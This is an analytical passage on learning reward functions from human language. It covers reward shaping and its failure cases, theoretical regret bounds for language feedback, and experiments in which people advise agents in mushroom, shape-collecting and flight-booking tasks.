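Designers often add extra rewards that guide an agent towards the real reward, a technique called reward shaping. Language is a convenient source of these extra rewards. For example, a program can count praise as +1 or turn "stay near the wall" into a bonus for every step near the wall.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a bicycle on a short road of four positions to show how adding rewards can go wrong. Every move along the road loses 1 point, and the last move, from the fourth position into the goal, earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for each move forward to speed up learning. The rider can then gain 1 point by going forward (−1 + 3) and back (−1), and can repeat this forever without reaching the goal.

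Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal but did not punish it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. A person who says "good" whenever an agent gets closer to its goal, and says nothing when it moves away, would create the same incentive.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, for how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is the change in potential:

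F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's usual discount on later rewards. Suppose the four positions on the road have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, the goal also has 0, and there is no discount. A move forward along the road still earns 3 extra points, but a move back now loses 3. Going forward and back loses 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added the bonus. Every route from the start to the goal collects 9 extra points, so the bonus can't change which route is best.

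The general proof uses the same idea. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, then the value with the bonus is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The potential-based bonus subtracts the same number from the long-run value of every action available in s, so the best action stays the best. This holds for any potentials, even badly wrong ones. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from trivial changes such as doubling all the rewards, any other kind of bonus can change the best policy in some environment.

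*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) applies the theorem to potentials from a model trained on images and text. It also notes two points from work that followed the theorem. In tasks that end after a finite number of steps, every possible end state must have a potential of zero. The potentials may also change during training, so the designer can keep improving them, for instance as new comments come in.

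Most bonuses that come from language do not have this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, states that its rewards lack this guarantee. Bonuses for every step are the riskiest, because an agent can collect more of them by taking longer to finish. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids that problem but can still change which route is best.

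Potential-based bonuses are too restrictive to express "spots are good" in the mushroom task. Each choice ends its patch and doesn't affect the next one, so the potential changes by the same amount whichever mushroom the agent picks. A bonus of 2 points for every spotted mushroom could express the advice, but it would change the agent's goal. In a patch with solid red (worth 0), spotted blue (−1) and striped blue (−3), the agent would take the spotted blue, which earns 1 point with the bonus, instead of the solid red. More experience would not correct this, because the agent receives the bonus every time.

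If the 2 points go into the agent's initial estimate instead of its reward, the agent can still learn the true value. Suppose a spotted red mushroom is worth 1 and a Q-learner has α = 0.5. If its estimate starts at 2, it moves to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, approaching the true value. If its estimate starts at 0 but each tasting pays a bonus of 2, it moves to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, approaching 3. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but uses the potentials as its initial value estimates. This safe form of shaping therefore acts much like a prior that experience can override.

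The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential of a state is the total reward that the best policy would collect from there, because the agent then only has to look one step ahead. A person who tells the agent roughly how far it is from the goal is estimating that total, but a misleading estimate could make the agent explore in the wrong places. Ng and colleagues reported substantial reductions in learning time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed on a humanoid robot, although the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their scale.

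A more basic limit is that potential-based shaping can help an agent learn faster but can't help it recover the intended reward. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy for the reward the task already has. If that reward omits something the person cares about, turning the person's words into a potential won't add it to the agent's goal. A bonus that does change the goal might bring it closer to what the person wants, but only if the designer has translated the words into the right number.

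### Language as a fixed choice

The simplest way to use an instruction is to obey it. The literal agents of Sumers and colleagues did this when a patch contained the named mushroom and used Thompson sampling when it did not.

"Take the spotted red mushroom" helps such an agent immediately. In the 28 patches that contain one, a random pick earns 0.25 points on average, while following the instruction earns 1. But 13 of those patches also contain a spotted green or solid green mushroom, which is worth more. Once the agent has learned all the feature values, it earns 20 fewer points over the 84 patches by obeying than by choosing for itself. This loss of about 0.24 points per patch continues for as long as it obeys.

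The designer could let the instruction expire after a number of patches or let the agent overrule it when the evidence is strong enough. The agent could also treat the instruction as evidence about the reward, as the pragmatic listener does, and incorporate the result into its prior.

Sumers and colleagues suggest, however, that obedience may be optimal when the agent doesn't need autonomy, or when the person's preferences depend on what happened earlier. Someone who never wants the same kind of mushroom twice in a row can't express this as a fixed value for each kind, but can say which one to take next. An agent that overruled that instruction based on its own estimates would be relying on a reward function that leaves out this preference.

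### Language as a source of better attempts

An agent learns little from trial and error if all its attempts fail. This often happens to language models that are learning to solve mathematics problems. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to a question, a checker scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. If all the answers are wrong, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

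Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, use written critiques to get past this point:

1. The model writes a group of answers, and a checker scores and criticises each one.
2. If none is right, the model sees the question again, together with its own answer and the critique, and writes a revised answer.
3. The checker scores the revisions, and a few of them join the original answers, with correct ones taking priority.
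4. The model trains on the mixed group.

Suppose seven original answers fail and one revision succeeds. The average score is then 1/8, so the correct answer is 7/8 above the average and each failure is 1/8 below it. Training makes the model more likely to write the correct answer when it sees only the question. The critique leads the model to an answer it was unlikely to find by itself, but is never used as a reward.

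That also makes the method delicate, because a revised answer can be so unlike the model's usual output that training on it destabilises the model. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues include only a few revisions in each group. The critique can also be wrong, or the model may fail to use it.

A correct revision still has to pass the checker. If a person writes "this is right, but a beginner couldn't follow it", a checker that scores only the final answer will score a clearer version no higher. This approach therefore helps the model get high scores faster, but it can teach the model something new about what people want only if the scores also reflect it.

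### A lock that gives hints

A combination lock illustrates how much language might speed up learning. A lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 possible codes. An ordinary lock shows only that an attempt was wrong, so someone trying every code in turn needs about 5,000 attempts on average and 10,000 at worst.

Now suppose that a display shows which of the four digits are right. The person can start with 0000, keep any digits that are right, and change all the others to 1, then to 2, and so on. This always opens the lock within 10 attempts, and takes 8.5 on average. Other hints lead to other limits:

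| Response to a wrong attempt | Attempts needed at worst |
|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 10,000 |
| Position of the first wrong digit | 37 |
| Which digits are right | 10 |
| Position of the first wrong digit, and the correct digit | 5 |
| The whole code | 2 |

A fifth dial would raise the limit for the ordinary lock to 100,000 attempts, but the limit for a lock with a display that shows which digits are right would still be 10. Researchers are referring to this difference in growth when they call learning from language exponentially faster than learning from reward. The claim depends on the problem having parts that feedback can address separately.

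We can compare kinds of feedback by counting the bits they supply. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding one code among 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits. The ordinary lock supplies an average of only 0.0015 bits on the first attempt, because "wrong" was nearly certain. The display that shows which digits are right has 16 possible patterns, so it can supply at most 4 bits. On the first attempt it supplies about 1.9, because each digit is probably wrong.

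A preference comparison gives an agent at most 1 bit of information, because it has two possible answers. If the agent was already 90% sure which option the person would prefer, it can expect to gain only about 0.47 bits. In the mushroom experiment of Sumers and colleagues, people could choose from 16 descriptions (four features with four possible values each), so each description could give at most 4 bits. An agent would need at least four comparisons to get 4 bits.

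But a listener won't usually get all 4 bits. Suppose each feature is equally likely to have any of the four values, and a truthful speaker picks a feature at random to describe. The stated value supplies 2 bits, and the choice of feature supplies none because it doesn't depend on the rewards. If the speaker instead describes a feature with the largest positive or negative value, a listener who knows this can extract about 2.3 bits. Bits also don't measure how useful the information is. For a forager, a comparison that settles which mushroom to eat is more useful than a precise description of a mushroom that never turns up.

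Liu and Li cite an earlier result that the average regret of Thompson sampling after T choices among K actions is at most of the order of √(H · K · T), where H is the uncertainty, in bits, about which action is best. An utterance that halves this uncertainty lowers the bound by about 30%. But the result averages over problems drawn from the agent's own prior, so it assumes that the prior is right and doesn't cover cases where an utterance makes the agent confident but wrong.

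### A theory of learning from language feedback

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) offer a more general theory in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In their setting, the agent chooses an action and receives text in response. Each action also has a reward between 0 and 1, but the agent never sees it and has to work out from the text alone which actions have high rewards.

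It does this by considering hypotheses. A hypothesis is a description of the problem that is complete enough to determine both the reward of every action and the feedback that would follow it. For the lock, "the code is 4729" is a hypothesis. The theory requires that the true hypothesis is among those that the agent considers, and it makes three further assumptions:

- Given a hypothesis, the agent can work out the reward of any action.
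- The agent can check a hypothesis against the feedback. It has a function, the "hypothesis verifier", that returns 0 if the two are consistent and a penalty of up to 1 if they are not.
- The feedback is unbiased, which means that the true hypothesis has the lowest penalty on average. Individual comments can be wrong as long as the errors do not systematically favour another hypothesis.

The verifier doesn't need access to the right answer. If the agent tries 4000 and learns that only the first digit is right, the verifier rules out every code that doesn't start with 4 or has a 0 in a later position. That leaves 729 of the 10,000 codes.

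Xu and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by its *transfer eluder dimension*. This is the length of the longest possible series of attempts in which each attempt can still teach something about the reward to an agent that understands all the feedback. An attempt can do this if two hypotheses that the earlier feedback doesn't distinguish predict different rewards for it. (The exact definition allows for small differences in reward and small penalties.) If the dimension is low, feedback on a few actions is enough to determine the rewards of all the others.

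For a hidden sequence of L steps with S options at each step, they calculate that the dimension is on the order of S^L if the feedback shows only whether the whole sequence is right. It falls to S × L if the feedback gives the position of the first mistake, to L if it also corrects that mistake, and to a constant if it gives the full solution. With four steps and ten options, these are 10,000, 40, 4 and a constant, consistent with the lock example.

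Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from language feedback is no harder than learning from reward if the feedback is discriminative. Feedback is discriminative if, whenever two hypotheses predict different rewards for an action, the feedback on that action helps to tell them apart. Feedback that includes both the score and an explanation meets this condition.

Their algorithm, HELiX, works by elimination. In each round it keeps the hypotheses that fit the feedback so far, with some tolerance for noise. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it finds the hypothesis under which the highest reward is possible and takes the best action under that hypothesis. For the lock, this means trying any code that is still possible. With the display that shows which digits are right, every failed attempt rules out another digit on each unsolved dial, so HELiX also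 needs at most 10 attempts.

Its regret after T rounds is at most of the order of

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can distinguish. There are also some logarithmic factors. Because the total grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. To halve this average, the agent needs up to 16 times as many rounds. Under stronger assumptions about the verifier, T^(3/4) improves to √T, and four times as many rounds are enough.

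The formula describes how regret scales, but it is a poor estimate of its size. With feedback on the position of the first wrong digit, d is about 40 and N is 10,000, so after 10,000 rounds the formula gives about 11,000, even without the extra factors. The agent can lose at most 1 point per round, or 10,000 in total, and it loses at most 36 before the lock opens. Xu and colleagues point out that d can be infinite even in easy problems. For example, if the feedback names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of other actions, HELiX needs only one step.

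Some experimental results fit the theory's ranking of feedback. Zhang and colleagues took a small language model already trained on right-or-wrong scores and collected the questions it still failed in all four attempts. When they told the model only that its solution was wrong, it corrected itself on 7% of these questions. Adding the right final answer made no difference, presumably because that doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. With a step-by-step critique, the model succeeded on 55%, even though only 60% of the critiques were valid. However, another model wrote the critiques, and it may have contributed knowledge as well as pointing out mistakes.

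Xu and colleagues tested HELiX in the games Battleship and Minesweeper, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposing hypotheses and scoring actions. HELiX earned more reward than the same model considering one hypothesis at a time. In both games, though, the feedback comes from a program that is always truthful and refers to the state of the board.

### Where people may not fit the theory

People make systematic errors as well as random ones. A polite adviser who calls every bad mushroom "fine" violates the assumption of unbiased feedback, and more feedback from this adviser would only make the agent more confident in the wrong hypothesis. Xu and colleagues show that small violations add a limited amount to the bound on regret in every round. If the true hypothesis can have an average penalty up to Δ above the minimum, the added amount is of the order of √Δ. For Δ = 0.01, that is 0.1 points per round,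 up to a constant factor.

The agent may also misunderstand what it hears. If it misjudges the rewards that follow from a hypothesis by up to δ, the bound rises by an amount proportional to δ in every round. This can happen even when the feedback is accurate, for example if the agent doesn't know which mushrooms a speaker means by "the pale ones".

Some comments are true and clear but have little to do with the reward. "You were quick today" won't help a forager choose between mushrooms. At the extreme, Xu and colleagues show that random text as feedback makes the transfer eluder dimension infinite. The agent's hypotheses may also all be wrong. If the speaker cares about smell and every hypothesis is about colour and texture, the agent can only settle on whichever wrong hypothesis fits best.

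Even when all its assumptions hold, the theory only bounds regret. That is enough for a lock, because the right code stays the same. But a literal agent would also have no regret if an expert named the best mushroom in every patch, and it would be no better at choosing mushrooms once the expert left.

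## Experiments with human speakers and a known target reward

To test whether an agent has learned what a speaker wants, researchers need to know the speaker's reward function. People usually can't write down their own, so three studies assigned them one. A participant might learn that pink squares are valuable, or that they dislike flying JetBlue, and then have to describe this in words. The researchers could then compare the agent's choices with the best choices under the assigned reward function.

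This design makes the speaker's job unusually easy because participants could look up exact values, which nobody can do with a real preference. In all three studies, the true reward was also a weighted sum of features already available to the agent. The scores therefore measure how well an agent can learn a preference of the expected form from somebody who knows it precisely.

### Turning chat messages into rewards

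In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers and colleagues paired up 208 people in an online game. One player, the learner, steered a robot around a field and collected coloured shapes without seeing their values. The other player, the teacher, could see the values. Each level had 20 shapes, five in each corner, and the learner had eight seconds, enough to reach one corner. The teacher could then write anything in a chat window. Each of the 104 pairs played ten levels, which produced 1,040 messages.

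Objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. For each teacher, colour determined whether an object added or subtracted points, and shape determined how many. For example, pink squares might be worth 8 to 10 points and pink triangles 1 to 3. The researchers made 36 reward functions by swapping the colours and shapes.

Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of the rounds, descriptions in 34%, and commands given in retrospect ("Top left would have been better") in 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move on to praise as the learner improved. Commands were probably rare because it is hard to specify the best set of objects to collect, and much easier to say which kinds are good.

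An agent that wants to use such messages has to work out how positive each one is and what it is about. The program by Sumers and colleagues splits messages at punctuation marks and passes each piece to a sentiment analyser built for social media. The analyser rates the tone, which the researchers rescaled to run from −30 to 30. "Keep it up excellent" gets +17. A classifier trained on 685 labelled messages then sorts the piece into one of the three forms, and the form determines what the sentiment applies to:

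- Praise or criticism applies to the objects that the learner has just collected.
- A command in retrospect applies to the objects in the corner that it names.
- A description applies to the features that it mentions.

The result is a list f that gives each of the nine kinds of object (three colours times three shapes) a share of the message, with the shares adding up to 1. The agent assumes that the sentiment ζ is the average value of these objects, weighted by their shares, plus some noise:

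ζ = f · w + noise (variance 1/2)

Here w is the list of nine values the agent is learning. The agent starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25 for each value, and updates its estimates by Bayes' rule after every message. This is Bayesian linear regression. The mushroom agent uses the same method to learn from tasting, but here the teacher's tone replaces the taste.

Suppose the learner collects three pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent". The estimated value of pink squares rises to 19.8, while that of yellow circles rises only to 6.6, because the learner collected more pink squares. Later the teacher writes "I think Yellow is bad", which has a sentiment of −16. Yellow circles drop to −9.4. Pink squares rise to 24.9, although the message doesn't mention them, because the regression now attributes more of the earlier praise to them. The regression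 can therefore resolve some of the ambiguity of praise if other messages refer to some of the same objects.

These estimates are well above the game's maximum of 10 points, but this does little harm here because the agent only compares totals. A bigger problem is that the sentiment analyser measures how strongly a teacher words a message, not how much the objects are worth. If a teacher calls mediocre objects "excellent" and the best ones "good", the agent will rank them in the wrong order.

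### Inferring something from what teachers leave out

Sumers and colleagues called this program the "literal" model and built a "pragmatic" version with two extra rules. When a message names something in a neutral tone, such as "pink circles", the agent treats it as approval, with a sentiment of +15. After every update, it also makes a negative update (−30) to all features the message wasn't about, on the assumption that teachers mention what is worth collecting. These are rules of thumb. Unlike the pragmatic listener in the mushroom task, the program doesn't consider which other messages the teacher could have sent.

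The third program, a small neural network, learned the whole mapping from examples. It took the words of a message and a count of the objects the learner had collected, and produced the nine values. The researchers had only 388 rounds to train it on after balancing good and bad games. They created more examples by swapping colours and shapes in both the game and the message, so that "pink is good" also became "blue is good", with the values changed to match.

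The researchers then recruited 148 new participants and had each teach one of the three programs. They also replayed the messages from the original human pairs to each program. The table shows scores as a percentage of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten levels.

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
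| Human | – | 44.3 |

The evidence that the pragmatic program outperforms the literal one is fairly strong. Pooling live and replayed games, Sumers and colleagues estimated its advantage at 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). They found no reliable difference between the literal program and the network. Performance improved faster over the levels with live teachers than with replayed messages, probably because a live teacher can respond to the current learner's mistakes.

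The comparison with human learners is harder to interpret. The humans saw their score after every level, which gave them some information about the rewards that the programs had to learn from language. Given that advantage, the pragmatic program did well to come within 1.5 points of them. But the humans also had to steer a robot by hand against the clock, and the researchers kept pairs in which the learner ignored the teacher or the teacher hadn't understood the game. The human learners earned less than half of the available points, so "near-human" performance here means close to that score.

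The score also mixes how quickly a program learned with how much it had learned by the end. A program that had learned none of the rewards for five levels and all of them afterwards could get the same average as one that had half learned them from the start. No program learned from the game's own rewards, so the study doesn't show whether language speeds up learning by trial and error. But every level had a new arrangement of objects, so the results do show that agents can recover a good part of a reward function from unrestricted chat.

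Sumers and colleagues also tested each form of feedback separately. They drew messages from the whole collection and had the program play 100 new levels after each one. The pragmatic program averaged 58.2% of the possible score with only descriptions, 50.4% with only evaluative feedback and 31.7% with only retrospective commands. The literal program averaged 40.6% with the same descriptions, probably because a literal learner that hears pink squares are good stays neutral about the other eight kinds of object and keeps picking some of them up, while the pragmatic learner leaves them alone. Avoiding unmentioned objects works well in a game where a few kinds are worth a lot, but it would hurt an agent whose teacher mentions only one of many good things.

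The neural network scored 53.2% on descriptions, better than the literal program, but it handled negative descriptions badly. Teachers rarely wrote messages like "pink squares are bad", so the network had few examples to learn from. This failure is worrying for agents outside games, because warnings often take this form.

### Requests that also reveal preferences

People often reveal what they like while asking for something specific. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) used a flight-booking game built around such requests. One player was a customer with assigned preferences, and the other was an assistant who didn't know them. The preferences covered eight features: the price, the number of stops, the longest stop, how long before a meeting the flight arrived, and four airlines. Each feature had a random weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so a customer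 could easily want expensive flights with long stops.

In the first round, both players saw three flights and the customer described the one they wanted. In each of the five later rounds, the assistant saw three new flights and could either book one on a guess or ask for another message. A correct booking added 25 points to both players' scores, a wrong one subtracted 100, and asking subtracted 20. Based on that round's points alone, guessing was worthwhile only if the assistant was more than 64% sure. Customers therefore had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds.

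Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages in 813 games. Some applied only to the flights on the screen, such as "i like the flight that is $64". Others listed the customer's likes and dislikes at length. Many were in between. For example, "one stop that is short" picks out a flight but also suggests that the customer generally prefers short stops.

Their model treats the customer as a mixture of two speakers, one who wants a particular flight booked and one who describes preferences without regard to the flights on offer:

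S(u | w, s) = α · P_action(u | w, s) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | w)

u is the message, w is the list of eight weights, and s is the set of flights. P_action is the probability that the customer would send this message after finding the best flight under w and looking for words that would get it booked. P_reward is the probability of the message as a description of w. The agent starts with all preferences equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each message. Since customers wrote free text, the agent can't look these probabilities up in a table, and Lin and colleagues trained neural networks on top of BERT, an early language model, to estimate them. They called α "nearsightedness" and set it to 0.5.

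Suppose the customer sees a JetBlue flight for $400 and a Delta flight for $150, and says "the JetBlue flight". The agent considers three possible preferences. Assume that a customer who wants the JetBlue flight is equally likely to call it "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight", and that the chances of a customer using "the JetBlue flight" to describe each of the three preferences are 80%, 10% and 30%.

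| Preference | Flight wanted | Belief from the request | Belief from the description | Combined belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes JetBlue, ignores price | JetBlue | 50% | 67% | 59% |
| Likes high prices, ignores airline | JetBlue | 50% | 8% | 27% |
| Likes JetBlue, but cares more about low prices | Delta | 0% | 25% | 14% |

An agent that looks only at which flight the customer wants can't tell the first two preferences apart. An agent that looks only at the words gives the third preference a probability of 25%, even though a customer with that preference would have asked for the Delta flight. The mixture partly reduces both problems. It still gives the third preference 14%, because it allows that the customer may just have been talking about JetBlue in general.

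To measure reward recovery, Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 random sets of three flights and counted how often the agent picked the customer's best flight using its estimated weights. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For comparison, they calculated how an agent would do if it knew the exact weights of a few randomly chosen features and nothing about the rest.

| Agent | Best flight picked |
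|---|---|
| Infers preferences only from the flight requested | 52.8% |
| Infers preferences only from the words as a description | 57.8% |
| Combines both | 59.1% |
| Knows 2 of the 8 weights exactly | 51.5% |
| Knows 3 of the 8 weights exactly | 60.2% |

The combined agent beat the action-only agent by 6.3 points. The action-only agent represents earlier work that translated language into actions and then inferred rewards from those actions, so the result supports the idea that words carry information beyond the actions. But most of the improvement came from reading messages as descriptions. Also using the requested flight added just 1.3 points, a gain that was statistically reliable only after five or more messages.

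Lin and colleagues attribute this to customers' tendency to mention the features they feel most strongly about and repeat them in the next round, so the agent learns the most important weights early and little afterwards. But the flight customers want depends on all eight features, so every new choice adds some information about features that nobody has mentioned.

The agent lost accuracy for two reasons. First, the network that identified the requested flight was right only 74% of the time, and each mistake gave the agent false evidence about the preferences. When Lin and colleagues skipped the rounds the network got wrong, the combined agent's lead over the description-only agent after six messages grew from about 2 points to 6. Second, the fixed mixture treats "the cheaper the better" the same way as a long list of likes and dislikes. If the agent could have used whichever kind of evidence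 worked better in each round, it would have reached 62.9%. In practice it can't know which kind will work better, but the inferred horizon in the mushroom model is an attempt to solve the same problem.

These accuracies are probably higher than the method would achieve with ordinary customers. The researchers tested it on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which customer and assistant had understood each other best, and ordinary customers may be harder to understand. However, the preferences were random, so the agent could not benefit from knowing that most real people like cheap flights.

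### Asking for reasons alongside comparisons

Lin and colleagues suggest that customers could click on the flight they want as well as describing it, so that the agent doesn't have to guess. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) similarly combined choices and words in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. They collected preference comparisons, the usual way to train a reward model, and also asked people which features had mattered. If a person prefers one mushroom to another and mentions only the colour, the method treats the other features as irrelevant to the choice. It then creates extra training examples by swapping those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the same answer.

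This multiplies the data, but it can introduce errors. In the earlier mushroom task, for example, a person might prefer spotted green (3) to striped red (−1) and give colour as the reason. Swapping the textures creates a new example in which striped green beats spotted red, although both are worth 1. The error arises because the person gave the main reason and left out a smaller one, texture, as people often do.

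Peng and colleagues tested the method on 20 of the reward functions from the flight game, using the descriptions customers had written for them. GPT-4 converted each description into a list of the features that mattered. The list didn't record whether the customer liked or disliked a feature, so the agent had to learn that from comparisons. Even with these messy descriptions, the full method needed fewer examples than learning from comparisons alone to produce an accurate reward model.

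Another experiment used a mushroom task, in which 36 participants answered 30 questions each. The method again needed fewer examples to recover the reward, especially when few features affected it. But participants didn't necessarily give less information, because the full method also asked them which mushroom they preferred on each feature, and part of the benefit came from these extra questions. Participants who answered everything didn't take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, though with 12 people in each group the study could easily have missed a difference.

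Choices can be informative without any words if the agent reasons about them well. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) simplified the flight game to four features and used simulated customers who only showed which flight they preferred. An agent that applied Bayes' rule exactly picked the right flight in 81% of new sets after five rounds. Human participants in the assistant's role reached 47%, and eight language models from 2024 and 2025 reached between 37% and 58%. Training three of the smaller models to imitate the Bayesian agent raised their accuracy from 37–38% to 68–76%. Neither people nor language models, then, automatically use all the information in a choice. These figures aren't comparable with the 59.1% in the original game, which had twice as many features and required the agent to interpret free text.

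### One piece of advice per tourist

In the flight model, customers direct and describe in a fixed proportion. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues gave speakers a reason to prefer one or the other. Participants acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. They saw the patch the tourist was standing in and knew whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more patches without them (horizons of 1, 2 and 4). They could give the tourist one piece of advice.

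Participants chose their advice from drop-down menus with nine instructions and 16 descriptions. The researchers had cut the descriptions from 30 by removing "red", "solid" and the value 0, so that describing would not take much more effort than instructing. The cut also kept participants from wasting their advice on a feature worth nothing. Participants never saw what the tourists picked. Of 119 people recruited, 99 passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each of them advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 utterances.

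Participants gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. They mostly gave instructions to tourists who would make one choice (horizon 1) and descriptions to those who would make more. The difference between horizons 1 and 2 was very large, while the difference between horizons 2 and 4 was small and only just significant (p = .04). This fits the model, in which speakers have switched almost entirely to descriptions by horizon 2. Individuals varied a lot in how often they gave instructions, but nearly all of them used more descriptions at longer horizons.

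Sumers and colleagues then passed each utterance to several simulated listeners. To measure reward recovery, they calculated the average reward each listener would earn across all 84 possible patches if it had only that utterance to guide it. A listener that picks at random averages 0 per patch, and one that knows all the values averages 1.75.

| Listener | Average reward per patch |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
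| Pragmatic, always assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 |

All the pragmatic listeners did better than the literal one, and assuming the wrong horizon lowered performance, as expected. More surprisingly, the listener that inferred the horizon did better than the one that knew it, by a statistically significant but tiny 0.01. Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't follow the theory exactly. Someone advising a tourist with one patch to visit may still have been thinking about mushrooms in general, and a listener that infers the horizon can adjust to that.

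The researchers set β, the parameter for how reliably speakers pick the best utterance, to 3 because that value gave these two listeners their best results on the same data. Choosing it this way could inflate their results, but both listeners earned at least 0.85 at every whole-number value from 1 to 10, so their advantage over the literal listener doesn't depend on the choice.

Sumers and colleagues write that the pragmatic listener "successfully recovers" people's reward functions. This wording is strong, given that the best listener earned a little over half of what it could have earned with full knowledge. That is a good result for one utterance, but a listener that interprets "Green is +2" literally earns 1.28. The average is lower because participants often chose advice that suited the patch in view.

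### Where the pragmatic advantage came from

Sumers and colleagues found that pragmatic inference raised the average reward per patch by 0.42 for instructions and lowered it by 0.07 for descriptions. The overall gain of 0.15 is the average of these two effects, weighted by how often participants used each kind of utterance.

The literal listener is a weak baseline for instructions. Even the most valuable instruction, "take the spotted green mushroom", earns it only 0.75 per patch on average, because it picks at random in patches without that kind of mushroom. A listener that made almost any sensible inference about why the guide chose that mushroom would earn more.

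The small loss on descriptions is consistent with the pragmatic listener's mistaken assumption that guides exaggerate. A listener that took descriptions literally and reasoned only about instructions would have earned about 0.97, more than any listener in the study. So the experiment supports inferring rewards from instructions much more strongly than it supports this speaker model.

This pattern seems to contradict the collecting game, where the pragmatic program gained a lot on descriptions. But the two "pragmatic" learners make different inferences. The collecting-game program accepts a description as stated and also assigns a lower value to whatever the teacher didn't mention, which happened to suit that game. The mushroom listener instead becomes less certain of the stated value itself, an inference that rests on a wrong assumption about how people talk.

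### Regret with and without advice

Of the three studies, only the mushroom study also tested whether language helps an agent learn by trial and error. Sumers and colleagues combined each listener's conclusions with Thompson sampling, as described in the previous section, and let the agent pick mushrooms in 25 patches. They ran this five times for each of the 2,772 utterances.

| Agent | Regret after 25 picks | Reduction |
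|---|---|---|
| No advice | 12.14 | – |
| Literal | 10.23 | 16% |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 1 | 9.76 | 20% |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 4 | 9.67 | 20% |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 9.55 | 21% |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 9.42 | 22% |

A single utterance from a person reduced regret by roughly a sixth to a fifth. Most of the benefit came from having any advice at all. The literal agent's regret was 1.91 points lower than that of the agent without advice, and the best pragmatic agent's was another 0.81 points lower.

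Of the top two listeners, the agent that knew the horizon had slightly lower regret than the one that inferred it, although it had earned slightly less from the advice alone. Sumers and colleagues suggest that inferring the horizon leaves the agent more uncertain about the rewards, so it explores more. The difference is too small to matter much (0.13 points, p = .03), but it is an example of how the listener that recovers more of the reward may not learn with the least regret.

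Part of the gap between the literal and pragmatic agents arises because the literal agent always follows its instruction, and 57% of the instructions named something other than the best kind of mushroom. Those instructions may still have been good, because only a third of the patches contain the best kind, spotted green, so a guide who names the best mushroom in view will usually have to name another kind. A fairer comparison would be an agent that stopped following the instruction once it had learned to choose better without it.

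The size of the reduction also depends on how hard the task is without advice. Sumers and colleagues call their simulation settings arbitrary. They chose a fairly easy problem, with little noise in the rewards, to show that advice helps even when an agent can learn perfectly well alone. An agent that picks at random loses 1.75 points per patch, so the unadvised agent's total regret of 12.14 equals only about seven random picks, which left little regret for advice to remove. With noisier rewards, learning alone would take longer and the same advice would help more. The 21% is therefore evidence that human advice can reduce regret, but it isn't an estimate of the reduction in other settings.

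Even in this setting, the benefit is an average over thousands of runs. After accounting for differences between utterances, the regret of individual runs still had a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, about twice the average reduction in regret from advice. If one advised agent were compared with one unadvised agent, the unadvised one would often do better.

The menus removed most of the difficulty of understanding language. Each item had a fixed meaning that the agent knew in advance, whereas in the collecting game the researchers had to write lists of synonyms so that "magenta", "purple" and "violet" counted as the same colour. The mushroom agent could not have interpreted a free-form message such as "go for the dotty ones, mostly". The guides also spoke only once, before the agent had picked anything, so they could not correct its mistakes.

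## Experiments on learners that receive advice while they play

The mushroom guides gave one piece of advice about a series of one-step choices. In most tasks, actions have later consequences, and learners can discover many of the rules by playing. Researchers have tested people and simulated agents on such tasks with and without advice, mainly to see how quickly they improve. In most of these studies, the game's rules define success, and the language conveys facts about the game or how to play it. These studies can show that advice speeds up learning, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent can learn what a speaker wants.

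### Learning a video game from play and one message

In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) tested people and a computer model on ten simple video games with four levels each. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out which are deadly, which are useful and how to win. In the game *relational*, for example, some objects turn into new ones when the player pushes them together.

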